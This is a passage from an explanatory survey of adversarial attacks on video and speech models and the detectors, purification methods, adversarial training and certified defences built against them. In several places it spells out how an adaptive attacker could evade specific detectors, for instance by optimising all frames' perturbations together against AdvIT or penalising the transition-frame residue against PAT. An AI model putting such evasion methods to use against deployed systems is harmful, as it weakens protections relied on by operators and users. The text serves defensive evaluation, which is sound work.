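The score depends on the model's task. *Adversarial Attacks & Defenses in Video*, a conference tutorial (Lo, 2021), lists the simpler scores. For segmentation, where the model labels every pixel, the score is the share of pixels with the same label in both outputs. For human pose estimation, where the model locates the body's joints, it is the mean squared difference between the outputs.

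For object detection, the model draws a box around each object, and AdvIT measures how far the boxes overlap:

overlap = shared area / (area of box 1 + area of box 2 − shared area)

Suppose the model draws a box around a person in the pseudo frame, running from 10 to 50 both horizontally and vertically. In the current frame, the box runs from 20 to 60 horizontally and from 10 to 50 vertically. Each box has an area of 1,600, and they share an area of 30 × 40 = 1,200, so their overlap is 1,200 / (1,600 + 1,600 − 1,200) = 0.6. For each box in the pseudo frame, the detector takes the largest overlap with any box in the current frame, then averages the results. If the pseudo frame has a second box that overlaps no box in the current frame, the average falls to 0.3.

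This score doesn't depend on the boxes' labels, so an attack that changed a label from "person" to "dog" without moving the box wouldn't lower it. It also averages only over the boxes in the pseudo frame, so an attack that added false boxes to the current frame without changing the real ones wouldn't lower it.

An action classifier labels a whole clip, so AdvIT replaces every frame with a pseudo frame and compares the two clips. Xiao and colleagues used a recurrent network that outputs a score for every class at every frame. The detector puts all these scores in one list and converts the list into probabilities that add up to 1. With F for the probabilities from the real clip and F̂ for those from the pseudo frames, it calculates

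score = KL(F‖F̂) + KL(F̂‖F)

KL(P‖Q) = Σ p·log(p/q)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are equal and grows as they become more different. The detector calculates it in both directions because it isn't symmetric. For example, in a clip with one frame and two classes, if the model gives the classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 on the real frame, and 0.8 and 0.2 on the pseudo frame, the score is 0.08. If the probabilities on the pseudo frame are 0.1 and 0.9 instead, the score is 3.5.

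### What AdvIT detected

Xiao and colleagues first limited the perturbation to 8 pixel steps. The AUC was 1.00 in every segmentation test, including one where the attack made the model's labels for a street scene spell out "ICCV 2019". It was 0.98 to 1.00 for pose estimation and 0.97 to 1.00 for object detection. These ranges include tests in which the attacker also altered the earlier frames, independently of the current one.

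The team then varied the strength of the attack. For segmentation, the AUC stayed at 1.00. The other two tasks gave the following AUCs:

| Earlier frames used | Objects, limit 2 | Objects, limit 16 | Objects, limit 32 | Pose, limit 2 | Pose, limit 16 | Pose, limit 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.983 | 0.883 | 0.835 | 0.984 | 0.979 | 0.963 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.955 | 0.912 | 0.986 | 0.984 | 0.966 |
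| 5 | 0.999 | 0.979 | 0.952 | 0.987 | 0.986 | 0.967 |

Stronger attacks considerably reduce the detection rate for object detection with one earlier frame, though Xiao and colleagues describe the rate as falling "a bit". When the attack can change pixel values by up to 32 steps, the detector gives an ordinary frame a more suspicious score than an altered one in about one of every six pairs, compared with one in 20 when it uses five earlier frames. However, 32 steps is an eighth of the pixel range, and a viewer might well notice such a change.

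The flow doesn't have to be very accurate. Increasing the random noise tenfold raised the typical error of the pseudo frame from 0.088 to 0.16, apparently on a scale from 0 to 1, but the detector still caught every attack on segmentation.

For action recognition on UCF101, Thakur and Li's *PAT* (2021), which presents a rival detector, reports that AdvIT detected the sparse attack by Wei's team with an AUC of 0.97. Across all four tasks, Xiao and colleagues report a detection rate above 95% and a running time of 0.03 to 0.4 seconds, which they call real-time. Video at 30 frames per second leaves 0.033 seconds for each frame. If the reported times are per frame, only the fastest setting keeps up, and the slowest can check one frame in 12.

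### An attacker who knows about the comparison

Xiao and colleagues also designed an adaptive attack. An ordinary attack looks for a perturbation E_t that makes the model g produce the false output Y on frame X_t. The adaptive attack also tries to produce Y on the pseudo frames:

minimise L(g(X_t + E_t), Y) + (1/30)·Σ_z Σ_i L(g(P_iz), Y)

P_iz = warp( R(X_{t−i}, X_t + E_t) + α_z, X_{t−i} )

Here R estimates the flow, α_z is one sample of the random noise, and "warp" moves the pixels of the earlier frame X_{t−i}. The printed formula leaves out g for the pseudo frames, evidently by mistake. The attack averages over 30 noise samples at every step, as an attack on speech averages over rooms. The flow estimator was FlowNet2, so gradients could pass through the whole calculation.

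According to the abstract, the detection rate "stays almost the same" under this attack. The abstract also reports that a perturbation made against one flow estimator is hard to transfer to another, so a defender could benefit from keeping the choice of estimator secret.

But the attacker has very little control over the pseudo frame, because the formula uses the earlier frame X_{t−i} without a perturbation, so every pixel is clean. The attacker can influence the pseudo frame only by misleading the flow estimator about where those pixels should go. To make a segmentation model output "ICCV 2019" for that frame, the attacker would have to form the text by rearranging pieces of an unaltered street scene. If this attack fails, we learn little about what an attacker who can alter the whole clip could do.

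Such an attacker could optimise the perturbations of all the frames together. The pseudo frame would then be

P_iz = warp( R(X_{t−i} + E_{t−i}, X_t + E_t) + α_z, X_{t−i} + E_{t−i} )

and it would carry the perturbation E_{t−i}, which the attacker can shape to survive the warping. The formula in the supplement doesn't cover this case, and neither do its detection results, since the attacks there treat each frame independently. Their high AUCs show that separately made perturbations don't survive the comparison. For perturbations designed to agree with each other, they are at best an upper limit.

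A perturbation can move with the scene. *Hiding Faces in Plain Sight* (2024) describes a method of protecting people from deepfakes by disrupting the software that finds their faces in a video. To save computation, the method calculates a perturbation for one frame and carries it to the neighbouring frames along the optical flow, though errors in the flow leave some artefacts. AdvIT's third step assumes that the picture itself moves in this way, so the pseudo frame should contain roughly the same perturbation as the real one. The random noise in the flow might disturb the perturbation, but an attacker could average over that noise.

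The defender could add a check on the pixels. *Adversarially Robust Video Perception by Seeing Motion*, a 2022 paper on repairing attacked clips, reports that perturbations also distort the estimated flow, so the warped frame doesn't match the true one. An attacker would then have to keep the flow plausible as well as the model's outputs, which is not obviously impossible.

### Counting odd labels

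Jia, Wei and Cao (2019), in *Identifying and Resisting Adversarial Videos Using Temporal Consistency*, did without optical flow. (Wei had also led the work on the sparse attack.) They give a recurrent action classifier one frame at a time, with the links between time steps removed, and record the label of each frame. A frame is odd if its label differs from both neighbours' labels. With f(n) for the label of frame n and T for the number of frames, the detector calculates

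share of odd frames = (number of frames where f(n) ≠ f(n−1) and f(n) ≠ f(n+1)) / T

It treats the clip as clean below 0.175, reports a sparse attack from 0.175 up to 0.3, and reports a dense attack, which alters every frame, at 0.3 or above.

If ten frames are labelled A A B A A C A A A A, the frames labelled B and C are odd, the share of odd frames is 0.2, and the detector reports a sparse attack. If the labels are A A B B A A A A A A, two frames have a wrong label, but neither is odd because they match each other. If all ten frames are labelled B, the share is zero. The rule therefore detects labels that keep changing, but misses an attack that steadily produces one wrong label.

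Jia and colleagues chose the first threshold to balance precision, the share of alarms that are correct, against recall, the share of attacks that set off an alarm. At 0.175, precision was 68% and recall 88%. They describe the test set as 500 clean clips and 1,000 altered ones, but this can't be right. At the lowest threshold, recall was 95% and precision 58%, which would mean 950 correct alarms out of about 1,638, more than the 1,500 clips in the set.

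The figures fit a test with equal numbers of clean and altered clips, in which case the detector flagged about 41% of the clean clips at the chosen threshold. If a classifier recognises actions from movement as well as appearance, its predictions may well change between single frames of an ordinary clip, and each change can look like an attack.

Telling sparse attacks from dense ones worked even less well. With dense attacks as the positive class, precision was 58% and recall 75%, giving an F1 score (their harmonic mean) of 65%. Labelling every altered clip as dense would have given a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and a slightly higher F1 score of 67%.

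Lo and Patel point out in *Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos* (2020) that Jia and colleagues evaluated their approach only in a black-box setting. An attacker who knew the rule could easily evade it by adding a term to the loss that rewards the same wrong label on every frame.

### Looking for noise between frames

Thakur and Li's detector doesn't use the attacked model at all. It looks for traces of a perturbation in the pixels, after removing most of the picture. For each frame, it calculates a "transition frame":

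transition frame = (X_{t−1} + X_{t+1}) / 2 − X_t

A background pixel with the same value in all three frames becomes zero in the transition frame. This leaves mostly moving objects and anything else that differs between the frames, including a perturbation. A small convolutional network then classifies the transition frame as ordinary or adversarial.

To train this network without knowing the attack, Thakur and Li add random Gaussian noise to ordinary transition frames and use the noisy frames as adversarial examples. They draw a new standard deviation for each frame's noise, between 0.0001 and 0.05. They call the method PAT, for pseudo-adversarial training. It classifies a clip as adversarial if the network flags at least three of its frames.

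They tested PAT on the sparse attack by Wei's team and the generated whole-clip patterns by Li's team:

| Clips and attack | Frames classified correctly | Clips classified correctly | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCF101, 9 of 40 frames altered | 83.6% | 92.9% | 0.976 |
| UCF101, all frames altered | 83.5% | 88.3% | 0.941 |
| Jester, 4 of 16 frames altered | 75.9% | 80.7% | not given |

Accuracy depends on both parts of the method. When Thakur and Li trained the network on original frames instead of transition frames, it classified only 51% to 52% of frames correctly, which is close to guessing. With transition frames and a fixed noise strength of 0.01, it reached 80% accuracy on the sparse attack but only 65% on the dense one.

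If the 16% error rate for single frames applied to ordinary footage, an ordinary 40-frame clip would have six or seven flagged frames on average, and nearly every clip would reach the threshold of three and cause a false alarm. Thakur and Li report few misclassified clips of either kind, so the errors must fall mainly on altered frames or cluster in a few clips. Grainy night-time footage could be harder to classify, since the network is trained to treat random noise as a sign of attack.

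PAT takes 0.01 seconds per clip on a graphics card from 2017, much faster than AdvIT. Its advantage in accuracy is less clear. Thakur and Li compare its AUC of 0.976 on sparse attacks with AdvIT's 0.97, a difference of 0.6 percentage points. They also claim an improvement of about 17% over Jia and colleagues' detector, but the 77% they quote for it is an F1 score, not an AUC.

The transition frame has a blind spot that follows directly from the formula. Averaging and subtraction treat the picture and the perturbation separately, so what remains of a perturbation δ is (δ_{t−1} + δ_{t+1})/2 − δ_t, whatever the scene contains. For a single pixel:

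| Perturbation in three successive frames | What remains in the transition frame |
|---|---|
| 0, 3, 0 | −3 |
| 3, −3, 3 | 6 |
| 3, 3, 3 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 |

Comparing neighbouring frames doubles a perturbation that jumps back and forth, but cancels one that stays the same or changes at a steady rate. PAT could not, even in principle, detect the perturbation Li's team tried that repeats the same noise in every frame. A slow colour flicker would leave only a faint, uniform trace, and Pony and colleagues note that their flicker has no spatial pattern within a frame for an image-based detector to find.

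An attacker who knew about PAT could easily add a penalty on what remains in the transition frame, because the formula is linear and has a simple gradient. Thakur and Li don't report an adaptive attack. The penalty would limit the attacker's choice of perturbations, so a test is needed to show whether one of the same size could still fool the classifier.

### Patches that move with their wearer

A patch printed on a T-shirt stays consistent across frames because it moves with the person. Optical flow would carry it into the pseudo frame with the rest of the shirt. Designers also train such patches to work on folded and tilted cloth, so AdvIT's small random displacements would probably have little effect on them.

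*Real-Time Robust Video Object Detection System Against Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022) uses optical flow to track adversarial patches rather than to detect them. Its system, Themis, searches for patches in one frame out of ten. It finds small regions that produce unusually strong signals in the model's first layer, then covers each region in turn. If covering one of them changes the model's output while covering the others doesn't, Themis treats that region as the patch. In the other nine frames, it uses optical flow to predict where the patch has moved, so it can cover the patch without repeating the search.

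On videos of people wearing adversarial T-shirts, the attack reduced the detector YOLOv2's mean average precision to 0.03, and Themis raised it to 0.66. With the flow, searching only every tenth frame gave a detection rate within 5 percentage points of searching every frame.

In an adaptive test on still images, the attacker trained patches to produce weaker signals in the first layer. Themis found these patches in 82.1% of cases, but they fooled the model only 7.9% of the time. The attacker didn't try other ways to evade the search, such as using two patches that can each fool the model alone. Under the paper's voting rule, two such patches could pass as ordinary, because covering either one would leave the output unchanged.

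### An attack that keeps motion smooth

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ReToMe-VA*, tried to make the altered clip look natural both within each frame and over time. Instead of adding noise to the pixels, they used Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model that generates images. The attack has four main parts:

1. Convert each frame into the generator's internal representation and run the generator backwards for a few steps, so that the representation becomes partly noise.
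2. At each step on the way back, adjust the representation so that a video model to which the attacker has full access misclassifies the clip.
3. Penalise changes to the generator's attention maps, which largely determine the layout of a picture.
4. Within the generator, match similar regions across frames and merge their features, so that the same object receives the same treatment in every frame.

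The method is named after its last part, recursive token merging. Without this merging, the optimisation could alter each frame differently, and the clip would flicker.

Gao and colleagues made altered versions of 400 Kinetics clips. Versions optimised against Slow-50, a 3D convolutional network, fooled that network 96.5% of the time and eight others 54.6% of the time on average. Four of those eight were video transformers, which were fooled 25% to 40% of the time. Versions optimised against the transformer Motionformer fooled three other transformers 64% to 91% of the time.

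One of the paper's measures of smoothness closely resembles the first half of AdvIT. It warps each frame to the next by optical flow and calculates the mean squared difference between the warped frame and the real one. ReToMe-VA scored 58.7, making it smoother than most of the eight image attacks applied frame by frame, which scored between 57.5 and 95.6. Gao and colleagues give no such figure for unaltered clips or for an ordinary noise attack on video, so it's impossible to tell how far an altered clip stands out.

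AdvIT compares the model's outputs rather than pixels, so it could still flag a clip with a low figure if the false label depends on details that the random noise in the flow destroys. Gao and colleagues didn't test any detector on their clips, but they did test five defences that process the frames without comparing them with each other. The attack's average success rate on the eight other networks was between 41% and 55% with these defences, compared with 54.6% without them.

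### Video transformers and language models

AdvIT, PAT and Jia and colleagues' rule date from 2019 to 2022, and the action classifiers in their tests are recurrent or 3D convolutional networks. Lo's 2021 tutorial still described video-specific defences as an open problem. The detectors' AUCs don't automatically apply to a video transformer, let alone to a language model that answers questions about a clip.

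PAT would be the easiest to apply to a transformer, because it examines only pixels and doesn't depend on the model. AdvIT's test for action recognition could also work with a transformer that outputs one set of class probabilities per clip. The operator would replace all the frames with pseudo frames, run the transformer again, and compare the two sets of probabilities. Jia and colleagues' rule needs a label for each frame, which many transformers don't produce.

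Language models that answer questions about video raise two further problems. First, they often keep only a few frames. Eight frames from a ten-second clip are more than a second apart, which is too far for reliable optical flow in a busy scene, so the detector would have to build its pseudo frames from immediate neighbours in the full video, before the model discards them. Second, two answers can differ in wording and still agree. Instead of comparing texts, the detector could measure how much less probable the model's original answer becomes when the pseudo frames replace the original clip. A large drop would be suspicious. This would require running a large model twice for every question, and an attacker who kept the perturbation consistent over time could still evade detection.

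## Can inputs be cleaned or models hardened instead?

A detector can warn the operator about an input, but it doesn't recover what the speaker said or what the clip shows. A warning may be enough for a bank, which can ask a caller to repeat an order. It works poorly for live captions or a camera that watches for falls, because an attacker can stop the service by triggering the detector. Purification and adversarial training aim for a correct output instead. Purification processes the input to remove a possible perturbation, while adversarial training changes the model so that perturbations have less effect. For a few models, researchers have also proved that changes below a certain size can't alter the output.

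### Cleaning a recording

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model*, clean recordings with DiffWave, the diffusion model that Kühne's team later used in a detector. Their method, AudioPure, adds random noise in three small steps, removes it with DiffWave in three more, and passes the result to the classifier, which needs no retraining.

On a scale from −1 to 1, the added noise has a standard deviation of about 0.024. One of the gradient attacks in the main test could change each sample by at most 0.002, so the noise was much larger than that attack's perturbation at almost every sample. DiffWave then reconstructs a recording that resembles the ordinary speech it was trained on. Wu and colleagues prove that adding noise never makes clean and adversarial recordings easier to tell apart statistically, but the proof doesn't show how much noise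 is enough.

The noise added in three steps doesn't completely hide the perturbation. Changing each of the 16,000 samples in a one-second clip by 0.002 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 0.002 × √16,000 ≈ 0.25, about ten times the noise's standard deviation in that direction. Someone who knew the perturbation could still detect it, so much of the protection must come from the denoising.

The main test used recordings of the spoken digits 0 to 9. In the two gradient attacks, the attacker knew about each defence and took 100 steps.

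| Defence | Accuracy, no attack | Gradient attack, each sample limited to 0.002 | Gradient attack, ℓ2 norm limited to 0.253 | Query attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1% | 0% | 21% |
| Median smoothing | 100% | 1% | 0% | 21% |
| Adversarial training | 100% | 71% | 65% | 92% |
| AudioPure | 97% | 84% | 84% | 86% |

AudioPure gave by far the best protection against gradient attacks but lowered ordinary accuracy by three points. Adversarial training did better against the query attack, although the paper claims an advantage for AudioPure there too. AudioPure's larger drawback is that it increased the time to classify a one-second clip on a graphics card from 0.10 to 1.02 seconds, which is too slow for a live stream.

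Averaging the gradient over many random draws barely helped the attacker. But Wu and colleagues computed gradients with a method that reconstructs the intermediate states instead of storing them, which can introduce errors. Because there are only three steps, an attacker could store every state and might do somewhat better. On a second dataset, with four keywords, accuracy fell from 91% without an attack to 61% under a weaker, 10-step attack.

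The best amount of noise depends on the perturbation. Against a 10-step attack limited to 0.002, accuracy was 94% with one step of noise and 84% with five. When the limit was 0.016, accuracy was 0% with one step and 69% with five. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) notes that diffusion-based defences typically treat every input alike. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) describes an exception, which sets the amount of noise for each recording from the diffusion model's estimates. An attacker might then try to make an altered recording appear to need little cleaning.

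Spoken sentences are harder to clean than single digits. In tests by Kühne's team, DiffWave made DeepSpeech's transcripts of ordinary sentences less accurate. AudioPure did little to protect Whisper from resynthesised speech.

### Shuffling the frames

Changing the order of a clip's frames takes almost no computation. In *Temporal Shuffling for Defending Deep Action Recognition Models against Adversarial Attacks*, Hwang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found that action classifiers rely on frame order less than one would expect. They tested four models on 1,900 Kinetics clips that all four had classified correctly, replacing each clip with one of its frames repeated throughout. The models still classified 62% to 69% of the clips correctly, because seeing a horse and a stable, for example, is enough to recognise riding. Shuffling all the frames reduced accuracy less.

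The perturbations were more sensitive to shuffling than the models were. A gradient attack that changed pixel values by at most 4 steps reduced accuracy to between 0.3% and 8.3%. When Hwang and colleagues shuffled the attacked clips, accuracy rose above 50% on three models but not on the fourth, X3D. On I3D and SlowFast, it came close to the accuracy on shuffled clean clips.

However, the attacker had prepared only for the original frame order. An adaptive attack could average over random orders, or use the same noise in every frame so that shuffling leaves the pattern unchanged. Hwang and colleagues tested such static noise on unshuffled clips, and it reduced the models' accuracy to between 8% and 28%. It would probably still work after shuffling.

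Shuffling also removes information that some tasks need. Hwang and colleagues trained a small network on artificial clips in which only the direction of movement indicated the class. Its accuracy on fully shuffled clips was 28.7%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. A system that has to distinguish left swipes from right swipes could hardly use this defence.

### Training on attacks

Adversarial training makes the attack part of the training objective. With θ for the model's parameters, it is

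minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The inner part searches for the most harmful perturbation of each example, and the outer part adjusts the model to give the correct output anyway. Finding the true maximum is impractical, so engineers approximate it with a few gradient steps. With five steps, each update takes five passes through the network to build the perturbation and one more to adjust the parameters, about six times the work of ordinary training. A 16-frame clip has 16 times as many pixels as one frame. If computation grows in proportion, adversarial training on clips takes roughly 96 times as much computation per example as ordinary training on single frames.

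For transcription, the problem is that strong attacks take much longer to compute than attacks on classifiers, as Olivier and Raj (2021) point out in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*. The masking attack by Qin's team, for instance, took 5,000 steps per recording.

In the digit test, adversarial training did not reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. The model was 86% accurate against a 10-step attack like the one used in its training, but only 71% accurate against a 100-step attack. Hardening also works best against the kind of change used in training, as tests of the adversarially trained versions of Whisper on resynthesised speech showed.

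In *Overcomplete Representations Against Adversarial Videos*, Lo, Valanarasu and Patel (2020) trained a 3D convolutional network on UCF101 videos. An attack that could change each pixel value by at most 4 steps cut the network's accuracy from 76.9% to 2.6%. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack to 33.9%.

Lo and colleagues then added OUDefend, a block inside the network that tries to restore the features an attack has disturbed. It combines two branches, one that enlarges the feature maps to preserve fine detail and one that shrinks them to capture the wider context. Accuracy under the same attack rose only to 34.2%, a gain that might not appear in another training run. The average over six attacks rose from 48.0% to 49.5%, and about three quarters of that gain came from one attack that adds a visible border to each frame.

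These figures also apply only if the defender knows which attack to expect, because Lo and colleagues trained a separate network for each attack. They report accuracy on ordinary clips only for networks trained solely on such clips, so their results don't show how much adversarial training reduces that accuracy.

### Steering a model to its weakest part

A mixture-of-experts model contains several networks, called experts, and a small router that chooses which of them processes each input. The model can therefore have more capacity without running every expert on every input. In *Exposing and Defending the Achilles' Heel of Video Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) show that an attacker can exploit the router.

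Their joint attack finds the expert that the router rates lowest for a clip. It then looks for a perturbation that makes the router choose this expert and, at the same time, pushes the whole model towards a wrong label. The attack also tries to increase

( ‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ / ‖δ‖ )²

which measures how strongly an output g, of the router or of the whole model, reacts to the change δ.

The team attacked a four-expert model that had undergone ordinary adversarial training, changing each pixel value by at most 8 steps. The model's accuracy was 22.1% under a standard gradient attack on the whole model, 18.1% under an attack on the router alone, and 5.0% under the joint attack.

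Each round of training in the proposed defence has three stages. The first trains the router to keep its choice under attack, the second trains the experts that an attacker would steer the clip to, and the third trains the whole model. The table shows results on UCF101 from a separate comparison at the same limit. AutoAttack is a standard set of attacks for testing defences.

| Model | Ordinary clips | Gradient attack | AutoAttack | Joint attack | Computation per clip (billion operations) |
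|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense model, adversarial training | 54.5% | 24.8% | 23.3% | not given | 4.8 |
| Mixture, adversarial training | 49.2% | 19.2% | 21.4% | 6.2% | 1.8 |
| Mixture with OUDefend | 51.7% | 15.2% | 18.1% | 2.6% | 19.9 |
| Mixture, three-stage training | 54.3% | 36.4% | 34.3% | 34.0% | 1.8 |

The AutoAttack column is the fairest test of the new defence, because its training used attacks similar to the joint attack. Against AutoAttack, it scored 13 points higher than ordinary adversarial training, and the finished model needs 62% less computation than the dense one. OUDefend did worse than ordinary adversarial training against all three attacks. It also multiplied the computation by 11 here, although it adds only 1.8% to the number of parameters, which is why Lo and colleagues had called it lightweight.

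Some of the accuracies under attack are probably too high. The mixture with ordinary adversarial training did better under AutoAttack than under the simpler gradient attack, which suggests AutoAttack missed some successful perturbations. The three-stage model's accuracy under a router attack also rose from 51.9% to 52.4% when the limit grew from 8 to 10 steps, although a larger limit can't make the best attack weaker.

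Accuracy on unattacked clips remains low. Lo and colleagues' undefended network, which is the same type as these experts, classified 76.9% of UCF101 clips correctly. Hardening may therefore have lowered accuracy by more than 20 points, though the two teams trained their networks differently. Even with the new defence, the model mislabels about two thirds of attacked clips.

### Voting over noisy transcripts

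Randomised smoothing adds different random noise to each of many copies of an input and takes the model's most common output. A small perturbation hardly changes the distribution of the noisy copies, so it should hardly change the vote. Olivier and Raj applied this to speech, where a simple vote fails because 100 noisy copies of a sentence typically produce 100 different transcripts.

The system uses ROVER, a program that aligns transcripts and votes on each word separately. If the transcripts of three copies are "turn of the light", "turn off a light" and "turn off the night", the result is "turn off the light", which matches none of the three. The system transcribes 16 copies, which is 16 times the work, although a graphics card can process them in one batch.

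The attack on DeepSpeech 2 was a version of Carlini and Wagner's that averages the gradient over 16 noisy copies. Here σ is the standard deviation of the added noise, and the last column gives the perturbation's overall amplitude relative to the speech.

| Defence | Word error rate, no attack | Perturbation the targeted attack needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 4.5% |
| MP3 compression | 9% | 16% |
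| Smoothing, σ = 0.01, model trained on noise | 11% | 20% |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.02, model trained on noise | 14% | 40% |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.02, noise filter instead of training | 31% | 56% |

The attack still came close to its target sentence each time, but the perturbation became loud enough to hear. With a model trained on noise, three to six extra errors per hundred words seems acceptable for that benefit.

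Untargeted attacks remain a problem. When the perturbation had 3% of the speech's amplitude, the word error rate was 46% with the stronger noise, compared with 89% for the undefended model. Olivier and Raj consider perturbations this quiet hard to hear, so their claim of robustness to all inaudible attacks is too strong. The vote mainly restores accuracy on unattacked speech, where it lowered the error rate from 19% to 14%. It barely changed the results under attack.

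### What the guarantees cover

Smoothing also permits a proof. Suppose that a noisy copy of recording x produces a transcript within a word error rate k of some text s, with probability p above one half. Olivier and Raj prove that the same holds for x + δ, with a probability still above one half, for every perturbation that satisfies

‖δ‖₂ < R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. With σ = 0.02 and p = 0.99, R is 0.02 × 2.33 ≈ 0.047. If the change is spread evenly over a five-second recording, this allows about 5 steps per sample on the 16-bit scale. The largest change in the attack by Tramèr's team had a median of 46 steps, so the attack would probably exceed R.

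The guarantee applies to single noisy transcripts, not to the result of the vote, and s may still differ from what the speaker said. Even when the guarantee holds, a ten-word instruction could lose its "not" if k is 15%. Olivier and Raj did not certify any recordings, because estimating p reliably takes tens of thousands of transcriptions per sentence.

Wu and colleagues did certify digits, using 100,000 noisy copies of each clip. They could guarantee the correct label for 40% of clips against every change with an ℓ2 norm up to 0.25, and for 21% against every change with a norm up to 1. AudioPure was 84% accurate under attacks with a norm of about 0.25. The certified version needed noise about 20 times as strong as the noise in ordinary AudioPure, and it could certify the correct digit for only 45% of clips even without a perturbation.

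For video, *Robustness Guarantees for Deep Neural Networks on Videos* (Wu and Kwiatkowska, 2019) looks for the smallest change in optical flow that alters a clip's label. The proof relies on a limit to how fast the model's scores can change. If the correct class leads by 3 points and the lead can shrink by at most 1 point per unit of distance, no change smaller than 3 units can alter the label. This limit makes it possible to cover all possible changes by checking a finite grid of points.

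For one clip of a hammer throw, they proved that no change with an ℓ2 norm below 52.95 alters the label, and found an adversarial example with a norm of 5,670.31. The smallest change that alters the label lies between these two bounds, which differ by a factor of more than 100. If the flow is measured in pixels, a change of 52.95 spread evenly over a single 224 by 224 flow field is about a sixth of a pixel per value. Computing gradients for the upper bound took around 30 minutes per frame, and updates to the lower bound could eventually take hours.

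This calculation measures a model's robustness without improving it, and it covers only clips reconstructed from the altered flow. A colour flicker can change every pixel while barely changing the motion. Wu and Kwiatkowska calculated a separate bound for brightness, which guarantees that the label won't change if the increase has a norm below 548.68. On a 0–255 scale, that would be about 1.4 steps per value if only one frame became brighter, and less if several did.

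## How much does a reported detection rate tell someone who runs a detector?

A detection rate is little use without the false positive rate and some idea of how rare attacks are. Many of the tests described so far used about as many altered inputs as ordinary ones. An operator will probably receive very few altered inputs, so even a low false positive rate can produce far more false alarms than correct ones.

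### When attacks are rare

Suppose one recording in 10,000 is adversarial, and a detector catches 95% of the adversarial recordings and wrongly flags 5% of the ordinary ones. A million recordings then include 100 adversarial and 999,900 ordinary ones. The detector raises 95 true alarms and 49,995 false ones, so about one alarm in 527 is true.

For half the alarms to be true, there could be only 95 false ones. That requires a false positive rate of 95/999,900, or 0.0095%, which is about one ordinary recording in 10,500. With r for the share of adversarial recordings, the general rule is

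false positive rate = true positive rate × r / (1 − r)

The table shows what the same detector would do with a million recordings if attacks were more or less common.

| Adversarial recordings | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true | False positive rate at which half would be true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,500 | 49,500 | 16% | 0.96% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 49,995 | 0.19% | 0.0095% |
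| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 | about 50,000 | 0.002% | 0.000095% |

An operator rarely knows which row applies. But the number of false alarms hardly changes from row to row, so the operator can estimate the workload from ordinary traffic alone. For video, the estimate depends on whether the false positive rate is per clip or per frame. A camera running at 30 frames per second produces about 2.6 million frames a day, so a rate of 0.1% per frame means about 2,600 false alarms a day.

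The share of alarms that are correct in a published test depends on what share of the inputs is adversarial. In the test by Rajaratnam and Kalita, nearly half the clips were adversarial, and 91.8% of alarms were correct. If only one clip in 10,000 were adversarial, about 0.12% of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

AUC hides the problem in another way, because it averages over all thresholds, including those that no operator could use. Consider two detectors with an AUC of 0.98:

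- Detector A gives 2% of ordinary recordings a higher score than any adversarial one, and the other 98% a lower score than any adversarial one.
- Detector B gives 2% of adversarial recordings a lower score than any ordinary one, and the other 98% a higher score than any ordinary one.

If one recording in 10,000 is adversarial, a million recordings contain 100 attacks. Detector B can catch 98 of them with no false alarms, but detector A must raise at least 19,998 false alarms to catch any.

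Running a second test on every flagged recording would reduce the 49,995 false alarms to about 2,500 if that test also had a false positive rate of 5% and its mistakes were unrelated to the first detector's. But two tests that both look for unstable transcripts will probably make many of the same mistakes.

### What a small test can show

The segment attack that Yang and colleagues tried on their own detector succeeded on one of 50 clips, or 2%. The 95% interval for its true success rate runs from about 0.05% to 10.6%, so the result is compatible with an attack that works once in 2,000 attempts and with one that works more than once in ten. The attack would have a 2.5% chance of succeeding at most once in 50 attempts if its true rate were 10.6%, and a 2.5% chance of succeeding at least once if its true rate were 0.05%.

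They got the same result on a second collection. Combining the two into one test of 100 clips narrows the interval to between 0.2% and 7.0%. But the interval only accounts for chance in the choice of clips, not for the possibility of a better attack. Tramèr's team later designed one that succeeded every time.

Small tests are even less informative about rare false alarms. A detector that flags none of 100 ordinary clips could still have a false positive rate of about 3%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.0095%, a tester would need about 31,500 ordinary clips with no false alarms, or 44 hours of audio at five seconds per clip. This is feasible, since the test requires no attacks and LibriSpeech alone has about 1,000 hours of audiobook recordings. Audiobooks are unusually clear, though, so an operator would learn more from recordings of the service's own users.

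Choosing a threshold on a small set of clips causes a similar problem. Pizarro and colleagues chose each threshold using 100 ordinary and 100 altered clips, aiming for at most 1% false positives. The threshold therefore depended on the one or two ordinary clips with the most suspicious scores. When they applied the thresholds to new clips, including noisy ones, the temporal-dependency test wrongly flagged up to 9% of ordinary speech, depending on the recogniser.

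### Ordinary inputs that look like attacks

False alarms tend to fall on inputs that the model already handles badly. *Isolated and Ensemble Audio Preprocessing Methods for Detecting Adversarial Examples* (2018) tested detectors that checked how processing a clip of a one-word command affected the model's prediction. The model correctly classified 92.7% of the ordinary clips that passed, but only 40.4% of those wrongly flagged. Its accuracy on all ordinary clips was 90.3%, which implies that about 4.6% of them were flagged.

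This is a reason to expect more false alarms for speakers whose accents a recogniser transcribes poorly. Pizarro and colleagues report their results by language and recogniser, but not by accent. An operator could measure the effect of accent by comparing false positive rates between groups of speakers.

Background noise has a measurable effect. Pizarro and colleagues added recorded noise and room echoes to their ordinary clips, which raised the recognisers' average word error rate from 6.6% to 12.8%. They then compared these clips with targeted attacks that had no added noise:

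| Detector | Average AUC, clean ordinary speech | Average AUC, noisy ordinary speech |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal dependency | 0.953 | 0.933 |
| Noise flooding | 0.896 | 0.948 |
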